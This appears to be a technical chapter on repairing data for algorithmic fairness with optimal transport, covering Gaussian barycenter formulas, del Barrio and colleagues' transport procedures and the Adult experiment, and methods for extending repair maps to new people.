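Johndrow and Lum applied the chain to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The protected attribute was race. They adjusted age first, then the number of adult prior offences, then three counts of juvenile offences, and finally sex, using a regression model suited to each feature. They then trained a random forest to predict rearrest within two years of release.

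Without adjustment, the forest gave African-American defendants much higher predicted risks even though race was left out of the model. After adjustment, the distributions of predicted risk were nearly identical across races. The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, compared with the 0.70 that the maker of COMPAS reported for its own tool. *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (Lum and Johndrow, 2016), an earlier and shorter account, reported a rise in AUC from 0.71 to 0.72, so a change of this size in either direction means little.

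The adjustment did change how errors were distributed across racial groups. The table gives the results before and after adjustment at a cutoff of 0.5, using the data set's racial categories. The false positive rate is the share of people marked by the model as likely to be rearrested, among those who were not. The positive predictive value is the share of people marked as likely to be rearrested who were.

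| | African-American | Caucasian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.67 → 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.24 → 0.18 | 0.13 → 0.22 | 0.12 → 0.19 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.65 |

The gap between the highest and lowest false positive rates shrank from 12 points to 4, and Caucasian defendants replaced African-American defendants as the group with the highest rate. The gap in positive predictive value grew from 5 points to 12. Johndrow and Lum give these figures little weight because they regard rearrest as a biased record of reoffending. Police arrest African-American drug users at several times the rate of white users, although both populations use drugs at roughly the same rate, according to public health estimates. Johndrow and Lum argue for parity because of this bias, but their argument also assumes that rearrest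 is a fair measure within each race, which they concede may not be true.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the regression models are. If a model omits an important interaction between features, some information about race remains, so Johndrow and Lum warn against automating the procedure. They checked associations between pairs of variables, including pairs with race, and found that these had mostly fallen to near zero. But this check could miss a pattern involving race and two features together, as it does in the example with opposite correlations.

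### Who used the barycenter first

*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) credits a 2019 paper by Gordaliza and colleagues with formalising the task and proposing to repair data by moving each group onto the barycenter, but the idea is older than 2019.

The 2019 paper is the published version of the 2018 paper by del Barrio, Paula Gordaliza and colleagues. The 2018 version cites three earlier works that map the groups onto a common distribution. They are by Feldman and colleagues, Johndrow and Lum, and Hacker and Wiedemann.

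The 2018 paper deserves the credit for repairing multivariate data by barycenter, but not for bringing barycenters into fairness research. Feldman and colleagues had the rank formula and a W₁ barycenter in 2014, and with two groups their target is also the equal-weight W₂ barycenter. Hacker and Wiedemann used the W₂ barycenter by name in December 2017. They assumed continuous distributions and applied it to scores that a model or an assessor had already produced, though they allowed several scores per person. The 2018 paper moved the input features themselves, several at a time, with an algorithm for finite samples and a bound on the loss of accuracy.

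## The exact map when every group is Gaussian

Finding the map that moves several features together with the least total displacement usually requires an algorithm, but an exact formula exists when every group's features follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several features. A Gaussian distribution depends only on its mean m and covariance matrix C. The mean lists the average of each feature. The covariance matrix has the features' variances on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features (their correlation times both standard deviations) elsewhere. Below, m_s and C_s are the mean and covariance matrix of group s, and π_s is the group's weight.

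### The map from one group to another

The difference in means separates from the rest of the problem. If a transport plan pairs x in group 0 with y in group 1, the gap between them is the gap between the two means plus the gap between their deviations from those means. The deviations average zero, so squaring and averaging the gap leaves no cross term:

W₂(μ₀, μ₁)² = ‖m₀ − m₁‖² + W₂(μ₀′, μ₁′)²

μ₀′ and μ₁′ are the groups after subtracting their means. The best plan therefore shifts everyone by the difference in means and matches the deviations so that the average squared distance between them is as small as possible.

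For the deviations it is enough to multiply by a matrix A, because this turns one Gaussian distribution into another. If x has covariance C₀, then Ax has covariance A C₀ Aᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, so A must satisfy A C₀ Aᵀ = C₁. With several features many matrices do, since a map can also rotate people along the way. Brenier's theorem picks out one of them. The optimal map is the gradient of a convex function, and Ax is such a gradient only if A is symmetric and never reverses a direction. Multiplying A C₀ A = C₁ on both sides by C₀^{1/2} gives

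(C₀^{1/2} A C₀^{1/2})² = C₀^{1/2} C₁ C₀^{1/2}

The square root C₀^{1/2} is the symmetric matrix whose square is C₀. It keeps the directions in which C₀ stretches and replaces the variance along each with the standard deviation. Taking the square root of both sides and removing the outer factors leaves

A = C₀^{-1/2} (C₀^{1/2} C₁ C₀^{1/2})^{1/2} C₀^{-1/2}

The factors act from right to left on a person's deviation from the group mean. The first, C₀^{-1/2}, standardises group 0 to have variance 1 in every direction. The middle factor changes the covariance to C₀^{1/2} C₁ C₀^{1/2}. The last factor cancels the C₀^{1/2} on each side and leaves C₁. With one feature, the three factors are 1/σ₀, σ₀σ₁ and 1/σ₀, and their product is σ₁/σ₀, the ratio of the standard deviations.

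Standardising and then multiplying by C₁^{1/2} is simpler and also produces covariance C₁. But unless C₀ and C₁ stretch along the same directions, the combined matrix is not symmetric, so it rotates the group as well as stretching it and moves people further than necessary on average.

The formula for A also gives the distance. Writing Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal, so that Tr(C₀) is the total variance of group 0,

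W₂(μ₀, μ₁)² = ‖m₀ − m₁‖² + Tr(C₀) + Tr(C₁) − 2 Tr((C₀^{1/2} C₁ C₀^{1/2})^{1/2})

### The barycenter

The barycenter of Gaussian groups is itself Gaussian. *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2015) proves this by matching people into sets with one person from each group. If the matching makes the sets as tight as possible, their weighted averages form a barycenter. The tightness depends only on the covariances between matched people, and a Gaussian matching can reproduce the covariances of any other matching. Some Gaussian matching is therefore optimal, and its averages are Gaussian. Since the barycenter is unique, it must be Gaussian.

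Its mean m is the weighted average of the group means, m = Σ π_s m_s. The covariance takes more work. Let B_s be the matrix that carries the barycenter to group s. A point x of the barycenter then has a partner B_s x in each group. If the weighted average of the partners were some other point, moving x there would bring it closer to them overall, and the barycenter would not be optimal. So the maps must average to the identity matrix I:

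Σ π_s B_s = I

The formula for the map gives B_s = C^{-1/2} (C^{1/2} C_s C^{1/2})^{1/2} C^{-1/2}. Inserting it and multiplying both sides by C^{1/2} on the left and right gives the equation for the barycenter's covariance:

C = Σ π_s (C^{1/2} C_s C^{1/2})^{1/2}

C appears on both sides, so in general one has to solve for it numerically, but the equation has only one solution with positive variance in every direction. The repaired features of a person in group s are then

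X̃ = m + A_s (X − m_s), with A_s = C_s^{-1/2} (C_s^{1/2} C C_s^{1/2})^{1/2} C_s^{-1/2}

With two groups, the barycenter's covariance C has a closed form. If A is the matrix of the optimal transport map from group 0 to group 1, each point of the barycenter is π₀x + π₁Ax for some x in group 0, so C = (π₀I + π₁A) C₀ (π₀I + π₁A).

The inverse square root C_s^{-1/2} exists only if the group has some variance in every direction. It is undefined if one feature is the exact sum of others, but dropping the redundant feature fixes this. It is also undefined if the group has no more members than there are features.

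When we add up the squared distances from the groups to the barycenter, the equation for C lets us combine the square-root terms into Tr(C). The least average squared displacement therefore equals the total variance of the population minus the total variance of the repaired data. In the SAT example with equal weights, the pooled scores have variance 11,875 and the repaired scores have variance 5,625, so the average squared move is 6,250, or about 79 points root-mean-square.

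### Two worked examples

Suppose two equally weighted groups have mean zero and two uncorrelated features. The variances are 1 and 4 in the first group and 9 and 1 in the second. All the matrices are diagonal, so the equation splits into one equation per feature, and each standard deviation of the barycenter is the average of the groups' standard deviations. These are 1 and 3 for the first feature and 2 and 1 for the second, so the averages are 2 and 1.5, and the barycenter has variances 4 and 2.25. Averaging the variances instead would give 5 and 2.5, which overstates the barycenter's variances. The map multiplies the first group's features by 2 and 0.75, and the second group's by 2/3 and 1.5. The average squared displacement is 1.25, the difference between the groups' average total variance of 7.5 and the barycenter's total variance of 6.25.

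Separate repair failed on the second example, which has two standardised test scores with correlation +0.8 in group 1 and −0.8 in group 0. In group 1, the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal on which both scores rise together and 0.2 along the diagonal on which one rises as the other falls. In group 0, these variances are swapped. Both groups have these diagonals as their principal axes, so we can again average standard deviations, this time along them. The average of √1.8 and √0.2 is 0.894, so the barycenter has variance 0.894² ≈ 0.8 along both diagonals, and its covariance is 0.8 times the identity.

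The map scales group 1 by 0.894/√1.8 = 2/3 along the first diagonal and by 0.894/√0.2 = 2 along the second. In terms of the original scores, it is

x̃₁ = (4/3) x₁ − (2/3) x₂ and x̃₂ = (4/3) x₂ − (2/3) x₁

For group 0 the minus signs become plus signs. The employer who hired everyone whose scores totalled more than 2 would now hire 5.7% of each group.

Someone who scored 1 on both tests moves to 2/3 on both if they are in group 1, and to 2 on both if they are in group 0, where doing well on both tests is rare. Unlike Johndrow and Lum's chain, the optimal map treats the two tests alike, but it can still reverse the order of two people on a single test. For example, a member of group 1 who scored 0.9 and 0 moves to 1.2 and −0.6. The member of group 1 who scored 1 on both tests originally did better on each, but now has the lower score on the first test, 2/3 compared with 1.2.

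The units of measurement also matter once features are correlated. Suppose the second test's scale is ten times as wide, giving it a standard deviation of 10, and the correlations are unchanged. The barycenter's variances are then 0.36 for the first test and almost exactly 100 for the second. Nearly all the change falls on the first test, because the same relative change adds a hundred times less to the squared distance there. A designer can avoid this by first dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the whole population, or can deliberately give larger scales to the features that should change least.

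### Solving for the covariance

With three or more groups whose covariances stretch along different directions, someone has to solve the equation for C numerically. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues start from any guess S with positive variance in every direction and repeat two steps. They compute the optimal map from the guess to each group, and then they apply the weighted average of those maps to the guess. In matrix form, the next guess is

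S^{-1/2} (Σ π_s (S^{1/2} C_s S^{1/2})^{1/2})² S^{-1/2}

They prove that this iteration converges to C from any such start. After the first step, the total variance of the guess never decreases and never exceeds that of C. If all the covariances have the same principal axes, starting from the identity matrix gives C exactly in one step.

One test adds a third group, with variances of 2 and a covariance of 1, to the first worked example and weights all three groups equally. The procedure starts from the identity matrix, and its first step gives variances of 3.21 and 2.13 and a covariance of 0.40. The second step gives 3.23, 2.13 and 0.45. The procedure stops after five iterations, when a further step improves the objective by less than 10⁻¹⁰.

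A more obvious method inserts the guess into the right-hand side of the equation and takes the result as the next guess. It is much slower, and the case of one feature shows why. If the guess is four times the true variance, the plain method's next guesses are 2, 1.41 and 1.19 times the true variance, while averaging the maps gives the true variance immediately. In the first worked example, the plain method took 14 iterations. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues also ran both methods on random covariance matrices, 1,000 times for each combination of features and groups. The average numbers of iterations were:

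| Features | Groups | Averaging the maps | Plain method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 20.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 2 | 31.8 | 185.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 13.5 | 26.5 |

The random matrices often had almost no variance in some direction, so the test was probably harder than most real data.

Besides being slower, the plain method may not converge. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues knew of no proof that it does, and they quote an earlier report that with three features it converged only from favourable starting points. Xu and Strohmer nevertheless use it in their algorithm for fair data, and refer readers to Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues for the details. Anyone who uses the plain method can check the result by substituting it into the equation, but the better iteration takes hardly any more computation per step.

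### Why means and covariances are enough

The formulas use only each group's mean and covariance. With 50 features, these amount to 50 means, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances per group, regardless of the group's size. Estimating them takes one pass through the data. Each iteration then needs one matrix square root per group and a few multiplications, and the work grows with the cube of the number of features. With 50 features, an iteration takes milliseconds on a laptop. Computing a Wasserstein barycenter in general is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà published that result in 2022, according to the bibliography of *Provably convergent stochastic fixed-point algorithm for free-support Wasserstein barycenter* (2025).

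More groups only add terms to the sum. A lender who wants to hide both sex, recorded in two categories, and race, recorded in three, has six groups. Each group has its own covariance and map, and every map gives the repaired data the same covariance C. Adding a seventh group changes C and therefore every map, so the lender would have to repair everyone's data again.

The formulas also work for some non-Gaussian data. A location-scale or location-scatter family consists of all the distributions you can get from one distribution, with a density and finite variance, by multiplying its samples by a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues and adding a constant. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues prove that if all the groups belong to the same family, so does their barycenter, with the same m and C as in the Gaussian case. For example, the barycenter of uniform distributions over ellipses is also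 uniform over an ellipse. The distributions need not be symmetric. One of their examples combines a normal feature with an independent exponential one, which has a long tail on only one side.

"Shape" has a narrower meaning here than usual because the family excludes rotations. A uniform distribution over a square and the same distribution rotated 45 degrees about its centre have equal means and covariances, so the formula leaves both unchanged, even though the corners of each square lie outside the other. When groups do not share a shape, the formula equalises their means and covariances but can leave other differences.

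In the simplest case, the groups differ only in their means. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) prove in *Matching Code and Law*, an expanded version of Hacker and Wiedemann's paper, that shifting the groups shifts the barycenter by the weighted average of the shifts, whatever the shape of the distributions. Repair then adds the constant m − m_s to every value in group s, which is why the scores in their college example moved by exactly 0.25 in each group.

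### From the Gaussian formula to fair data

The mathematics is much older than its use in fairness. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Through Matching*, credit the Gaussian map to a 1984 paper by Knott and Smith. In 1990 Gelbrich showed that the distance between two Gaussians is a lower bound on the distance between any two distributions with the same respective means and covariances. Knott and Smith outlined parts of the barycenter equation in 1994, and Rüschendorf and Uckelmann developed it in 2002, along with the plain iteration. Agueh and Carlier proved in 2011 that the equation characterises the barycenter of Gaussian distributions, but they did not give a practical way to solve it.

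Cuturi and Doucet described averaging the maps in 2014. According to *Computing Barycentres of Measures for Generic Transport Costs* (2025), Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues were the first to prove that this iteration converges. Their result is weaker when the groups are not Gaussian, because the iteration can then have more than one stopping point. They construct an example with two.

Early fairness research came close to the Gaussian formula without using it. Feldman and colleagues drew their SAT scores from normal distributions, but their rank formula does not require normal scores. Zehlike and colleagues mention fair regression methods that match only the group means, such as one by Calders and colleagues (2013), and a rating model by Kamishima and colleagues (2018) that matches the first two moments. The transport maps that Zehlike and colleagues use assume no particular distribution.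 Xu and Strohmer appear to have been the first to use the multivariate formula to repair training data. They call its result the "pseudo-barycenter" because they also apply it to groups that are not Gaussian, where it is only an approximation.

Kim and colleagues instead use the map to pair people across groups while training a model, and they connect it to causal reasoning. In their example, each feature is a linear function of the others plus Gaussian noise, and the groups differ only in their baselines and in the overall size of the noise. One group's covariance is then a multiple of the other's, so the matrix A reduces to a single number, the ratio of the noise sizes. A person's transported features equal those the causal model predicts for that person in the other group. This interpretation fails when the groups' correlations differ, as they do in the second worked example.

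Xu and Strohmer also worked out how to repair the labels in the Gaussian case, as a safeguard for models that receive S along with the repaired features. An ideal model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average label for people with given features. If the features and labels are Gaussian, this average is a linear function of X̃ within each group, so it is Gaussian too, and the formula gives the map that equalises its distribution across groups. Within each group, the map multiplies by a number and adds a constant, so applying it to the labels changes their averages in the same way. If the labels are repaired with this map before training, an ideal model's predictions will have the same distribution in every group.

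For example, suppose the predictable part of a salary, in thousands, has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 6 in one group, and a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 in the other. With equal weights, the common distribution has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. The first group's labels become 50 + (8/6)(Y − 40), and the second group's become 50 + 0.8(Y − 60). The predictions then have the same distribution in both groups, but the labels may still have different distributions. If the original salaries had standard deviations of 10 and 12, the repaired ones have 13.3 and 9.6, so someone could still infer a person's group from the repaired labels.

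## Computing the barycenter from a finite sample

The Gaussian formula can miss differences in shape between the groups, but the algorithm by del Barrio and colleagues does not require the groups to have any particular shape. It represents each group as a list of equally weighted members and finds the matching between the two lists that requires the least total movement.

### The linear program

Write x_i for the features of the i-th member of group 0, which has n₀ members, and x′_j for the features of the j-th member of group 1, which has n₁. The cost of matching two people is the squared distance between them:

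c_ij = ‖x_i − x′_j‖²

These costs fill a table with n₀ rows and n₁ columns. A transport plan is a second table of the same size, whose entry γ_ij is the mass that person i shares with person j. The best plan solves

minimise Σ c_ij γ_ij, where every γ_ij ≥ 0, each row adds up to 1/n₀ and each column adds up to 1/n₁

This is a linear program because the objective and the constraints are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. The optimal plan gives the barycenter, which has mass γ_ij at the weighted average π₀x_i + π₁x′_j for every pair with γ_ij above zero.

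Most entries of the plan can be zero. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible set, and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the plans at these corners as sparse and tree-like. If you draw a line between every two matched people, the lines form no loops, so there are at most n₀ + n₁ − 1 of them. Each matched pair gives one point of the barycenter, so the barycenter needs at most n₀ + n₁ − 1 points, although the plan has n₀ × n₁ entries.

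### Unequal groups

When the groups have the same size, some optimal plan is a one-to-one matching and the repaired groups are identical, as in the example with two people in each group.

Real groups rarely have the same size. Del Barrio and colleagues use an example with one feature, four people in group 0 and seven in group 1. Each person holds a quarter of the mass in group 0 and a seventh in group 1. No number of whole sevenths adds up to a quarter, so the optimal plan has to split people. In units of 1/28, with both groups listed in ascending order, it is:

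| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st in group 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd in group 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3rd in group 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4th in group 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row adds up to 7 and each column to 4. The table has ten entries above zero, which is 4 + 7 − 1. With one feature, the best plan matches ranks, so it is the same for any scores.

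### One averaged point or several copies

Del Barrio and colleagues offer two ways to turn such a plan into repaired data. Procedure A gives each person a single new point, halfway (or at whatever the weights dictate) between their own features and the average of their partners' features. For a member of group 0 this is

x̃_i = π₀x_i + π₁ n₀ Σ_j γ_ij x′_j

The person's row adds up to 1/n₀, so multiplying by n₀ turns the sum into an average. Procedure B instead splits each person into weighted copies, one for every partner, and puts each copy at the weighted average of the person and that partner.

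Suppose the people in group 0 scored 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a test, those in group 1 scored 50, 54, 58, 62, 66, 70 and 74, and the two groups have equal weights. The repaired scores are:

| Group | Score | Procedure A | Procedure B (share of the person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45.9 | 45 (4/7), 47 (3/7) |
| 0 | 50 | 54.3 | 52 (1/7), 54 (4/7), 56 (2/7) |
| 0 | 60 | 62.7 | 61 (2/7), 63 (4/7), 65 (1/7) |
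| 0 | 70 | 71.1 | 70 (3/7), 72 (4/7) |
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 45 (all) |
| 1 | 54 | 48.3 | 47 (3/4), 52 (1/4) |
| 1 | 58 | 54 | 54 (all) |
| 1 | 62 | 58.5 | 56 (1/2), 61 (1/2) |
| 1 | 66 | 63 | 63 (all) |
| 1 | 70 | 68.8 | 65 (1/4), 70 (3/4) |
| 1 | 74 | 72 | 72 (all) |

Under procedure A both groups average 58.5, but they have no score in common. An employer who hires everyone above 60 takes half of group 0 and three sevenths of group 1. Under procedure B both groups have the same ten scores with the same weights, so every cutoff selects the same share of each group, and a cutoff of 60 selects half.

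The drawback of procedure B is that copies of one person can receive different decisions. The member of group 1 who scored 62 has two equally weighted copies, at 56 and 61, so with a cutoff of 60, one is hired and the other is rejected. An employer could pick one copy at random, which keeps the expected hiring rates equal but leaves this person's decision to chance. Averaging the copies' scores first would bring back procedure A and its unequal rates.

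Members of the smaller group are split into more copies on average. With groups of four and seven people and ten copies in each group, the average is 2.5 copies per person in the smaller group and 1.4 in the larger. If a minority is 10% of a large sample, its members can have about ten copies each on average, compared with 1.1 for the majority.

Both procedures can also treat identical people differently. If two members of group 0 both scored 50 and the program matches one with a 54 and the other with a 60, their repaired scores are 52 and 55. A designer can avoid this at no extra transport cost by dividing the partners equally among identical people, because any mixture of optimal plans is also optimal.

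### The Adult experiment

Del Barrio and colleagues tested the procedures on 29,825 records from the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote) to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from age, education level, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. They used 27,325 unrepaired records for training and kept 2,500 for testing. To match the situation of a company that can't change its model, they then repaired only the test records, in all five features together, and ran the already trained models on them.

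For comparison, they also repaired each feature separately, as Feldman and colleagues did. The table gives the share of wrong predictions and the disparate impact ratio, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Repair | Logistic regression: error | Logistic regression: ratio | Random forest: error | Random forest: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2064 | 0.496 (0.437–0.555) | 0.168 | 0.484 (0.429–0.54) |
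| Procedure A | 0.218 | 0.937 (0.841–1.033) | 0.2272 | 1.1 (0.976–1.223) |
| Procedure B | 0.2077 | 1 (0.905–1.095) | 0.2045 | 1 (0.886–1.114) |
| Each feature separately | 0.2132 | 0.94 (0.842–1.038) | 0.2152 | 1.091 (0.978–1.203) |

Gordaliza Pastor, in *Fair Learning*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter based on the 2019 conference version of the paper, gives the same figures.

Every repair roughly doubled the ratio, and all six intervals for repaired data lie above 0.8. The ratios from procedure A and from separate repair are within 0.01 of each other, and their intervals all include 1, so the experiment doesn't show that repairing the features jointly is fairer than repairing them one at a time. Ratios above 1 mean that the random forest predicted a high income slightly more often for women than for men.

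Procedure B had the lowest error of the three repairs with both models. With logistic regression, it led to about 3 more mistakes among the 2,500 people than the unrepaired data did, compared with 17 more for separate repair and 29 more for procedure A. These gaps are small, since an error rate near 0.2 measured on 2,500 people has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, and procedures A and B differ by one point. With the random forest they differ by 2.3 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

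The tiny loss for logistic regression is less impressive because the model was only slightly more accurate than a constant prediction before pre-processing. About a quarter of the people in the Adult data earn more than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everybody gives an error of about 0.25. Logistic regression's original error was only four points lower than that, and the random forest's was eight points lower. Procedure B raised the forest's error by 3.65 points, which removed nearly half of its advantage.

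A simulation in the thesis chapter reversed the order of the two procedures. It drew 600 people for group 0 and 400 for group 1 from five-dimensional normal distributions with the same covariance, with each of group 1's means one unit higher. The labels followed a different logistic model in each group. A logistic regression trained on 300 of these people and tested on the other 700 gave these results:

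| Repair | Error | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0943 | 0.531 (0.423–0.639) |
| Procedure A | 0.1629 | 0.959 (0.764–1.154) |
| Procedure B | 0.1874 | 1 (0.854–1.146) |

Procedure B doubled the original error and made about 17 more mistakes than procedure A, so its lower error on the Adult data doesn't hold in general. The simulation also doesn't require splitting anyone, because the groups differ only in their means. The Gaussian formula would add 0.4 to every feature in group 0 and subtract 0.6 from every feature in group 1.

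### Parity by construction

Procedure B's ratio is exactly 1 because the repaired data for women and men are the same weighted list, so it is not an experimental finding. The confidence intervals around 1 are also misleading, because the program would build a new plan for any new test data and get a ratio of 1 every time.

Del Barrio and colleagues computed the plan from the same 2,500 people on whom they measured the ratio. A bank or an employer cares about the ratio among people outside the sample, and the experiment included no such people. The plan is defined only for people in the sample, and De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025) point out in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data* that solving the program again whenever someone new arrives takes a lot of computation.

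The comparison is also unfair to procedure A. Two random samples from the same continuous distribution have no values in common either, so the mismatch between A's repaired groups does not by itself reveal anyone's sex. A fairer test would be to build the repair on half of the data, extend it to the other half, and measure how well a classifier can recover S on that second half.

Because the program matches everyone at once, each person's repaired features depend on who else is in the sample. Under procedure A, if the member of group 1 who scored 74 withdraws, the repaired scores of eight of the other ten people change. The repaired score of the person who scored 62 rises from 58.5 to 61, crossing the employer's cutoff of 60.

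The experiment also uses only one data set, one split into training and test data, and two models, neither of them retrained on repaired data. Retraining might lower the errors, since both models were fitted to raw data, which has a different distribution. The published steps don't mention rescaling the features. Without rescaling, a few large capital gains would dominate the squared distances, because capital gains run to tens of thousands of dollars while ages and weekly hours stay below 100. Del Barrio and colleagues also tried partial repairs on the same data, and some of these reached a ratio of 0.8 with less change to the records.

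### Computing cost

The program has n₀ × n₁ unknowns, so its size grows with the square of the sample size. The 2,500 test records give at most 1.56 million unknowns. All 29,825 records would give up to 222 million, and the cost table alone would take up to 1.8 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. For a million people in two equal groups, the table would take two terabytes.

The standard exact method is the network simplex algorithm, which uses the tree structure of the plans. It starts from any plan that satisfies the row and column totals and looks for an unmatched pair whose use would lower the total cost. Adding that pair to the tree closes a loop, and the algorithm moves mass around it, alternately adding to one entry and subtracting from the next to preserve the totals, until some entry reaches zero and drops out. It repeats this until no pair can lower the cost. With two people in each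 group there is only one loop, and moving mass around it changes p in the small table that introduced transport plans.

According to *A Survey on Algorithmic Developments in Optimal Transport Problem with Applications* (2025), the best bound on the running time of this method, due to Tarjan in 1997, is proportional to

(n₀ + n₁) n₀ n₁ log(n₀ + n₁) log((n₀ + n₁) c_max)

where c_max is the largest cost in the table. Doubling both groups therefore multiplies the worst case by slightly more than eight. The survey considers the method especially efficient for medium-sized problems. With a single feature, sorting each group is enough.

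For larger samples, Marco Cuturi proposed in 2013 adding an entropy term to the program, which makes it much faster to solve approximately. The resulting plan matches everybody a little with everybody else, so it suits procedure A better than procedure B. On the Adult test set, procedure B could produce up to 1.56 million copies per group with this plan, compared with at most 2,499 without the entropy term.

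### More than two groups

With k groups, each point of the barycenter is the weighted average of k people, one from each group, and the program has an unknown for every possible set of k people. Two groups of 100 members each give 10,000 possible sets, and six such groups give 10¹². An optimal solution for the six groups needs at most 595 of these sets, but which ones aren't known until the program is solved.

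*Wasserstein barycenters can be computed in polynomial time in fixed dimension* (2020) proves that, for any fixed number of features, an algorithm can find the exact barycenter in time polynomial in the number of groups and their sizes. However, the running times of all known methods of this kind grow exponentially with the number of features. The general problem, where the number of features is not fixed, is NP-hard, and *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute* (2021) calls this dependence on the number of features a "curse of dimensionality".

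Gordaliza Pastor notes that the argument for using the barycenter as the target carries over to several groups, and that only the computation gets harder. Parity on the sample doesn't require computing the barycenter exactly, since it holds whenever all the groups are moved to the same target. A designer can take any list of weighted points near the barycenter, solve one ordinary two-way transport program from each group to that list, and split people as in procedure B.

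## Transporting new people and data with many features

A bank that has repaired the records of 2,500 past applicants has no row in its transport plan for a new applicant. De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes (2021), in *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications*, consider three workarounds. The bank could send each new applicant to the nearest member of the other group, but that is no longer optimal transport. It could match the new applicants with a random subset of the other group, but their repaired features would then depend on which members were drawn. It could solve the whole problem again with old and new people together, but that takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size and needs new members of both groups.

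### Extending the matching to everyone

De Lara and colleagues instead turn the matching into a continuous map defined for every possible person. They build on a construction by Marc Hallin, Eustasio del Barrio and others, which preserves the property that makes a matching optimal, namely that no exchange of partners among any number of people lowers the total squared distance. The construction has four steps.

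1. Take equally many people from each group, match them at the least total squared distance, and write x′_i for the partner of x_i.
2. Give every pair a number ψ_i so that x_i · (x′_i − x′_j) ≥ ψ_i − ψ_j + 2ε whenever i and j differ. Choose the numbers that make ε as large as possible.
3. Send a new person x to the partner x′_i with the largest value of x · x′_i − ψ_i. This divides the feature space into regions, and everyone in a region gets the same partner.
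4. Smooth the jumps between regions. Find the point z that minimises max_i (z · x′_i − ψ_i) + ‖z − x‖²/(2ε), and send x to (x − z)/ε.

If all the partners' features lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, the smoothed map is guaranteed to send each sampled person to their own partner, so a designer should centre and rescale the partners' features first.

In the small hiring example with groups {1, 4} and {2, 3}, the matching pairs 1 with 2 and 4 with 3. The largest possible ε is 0.75, and the boundary between the two regions is at 2.5. If the second group's scores are centred on zero during the calculation, the smoothed map sends everyone below 2.125 to 2 and everyone above 2.875 to 3, and rises linearly in between. Under equal weights, a repaired score is the midpoint between a person's score and their partner's. A new member of the first group who scores 2 stays at 2, while one who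 scores 7 gets the partner 3 and moves to 5. The map never sends anyone outside the range of the sampled partners, however high or low they score.

The number ε is a quarter of the smallest average increase in squared distance per person that an exchange of partners would cause. In the example, the only possible exchange raises the total squared distance from 2 to 8, an increase of 3 per person. In a large sample, some exchange usually increases the distance very little, so ε is close to zero and the smoothing has little effect. Two applicants with nearly identical features can then get different partners because they are on opposite sides of a boundary.

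De Lara and colleagues prove that the map approaches the true optimal map as the sample grows, if the first group's distribution has a positive density over a convex region. If the true map is also continuous and the second group's features are bounded, the largest error within any bounded region shrinks to zero. Counts and categories do not meet these conditions, nor do features such as capital gains, which are zero for most people. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a designer can't use it to decide how large a sample to collect. Building the map takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size, the same order as the matching itself. Each new person then requires a small optimisation, which takes time proportional to the sample size.

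De-Diego and colleagues developed a faster implementation for fairness, called Extended Total Repair. They compute the matching with an auction algorithm, in which people raise their bids for partners until everyone has one, and use a similar scheme to find ε. For the smoothing step, they use stochastic subgradient descent, which takes many quick, approximate steps towards the minimum. For cross-validation, they recommend computing the repair on the training part of the data and applying the extended map to the held-out part. Del Barrio and colleagues' Adult experiment did not include this out-of-sample test. De-Diego and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on German credit records, where they predicted applicants' level of risk, and judged the results satisfactory. Their method assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the sample.

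### Repairing an archive from a small labelled sample

Organisations often hold large archives but know the protected attribute of only a few people in them. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, design the repair on this small labelled sample, the research data, and then apply it to the archive. They give the example of a job opening where every applicant submits a career history, but only some volunteer their religion and gender in a survey.

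They smooth the research data into an estimated density for each group and compute the transport between points spread over the range of the feature, rather than between individual people. They then repair each archive record using the plan's entries for the points close to it. There can be far fewer points than archive records, so the plans are quick to compute and apply. The repair still requires the group of each archive record, so the organisation has to estimate any that are missing.

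They describe the transport for a single numerical feature. Applying it to several features one at a time does not repair the relations between them, including the opposite correlations that made separate repair fail.

Langbridge and colleagues also aim for a different kind of fairness. They introduce an unprotected attribute U, such as whether a person has a college education, and require the features to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same U:

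X ⊥ S given U

They therefore repair the data separately for graduates and non-graduates. They argue that differences in education between racial groups are a societal problem that a data repair shouldn't try to fix, whereas predicting different incomes for equally educated people of different races is a fault of the model.

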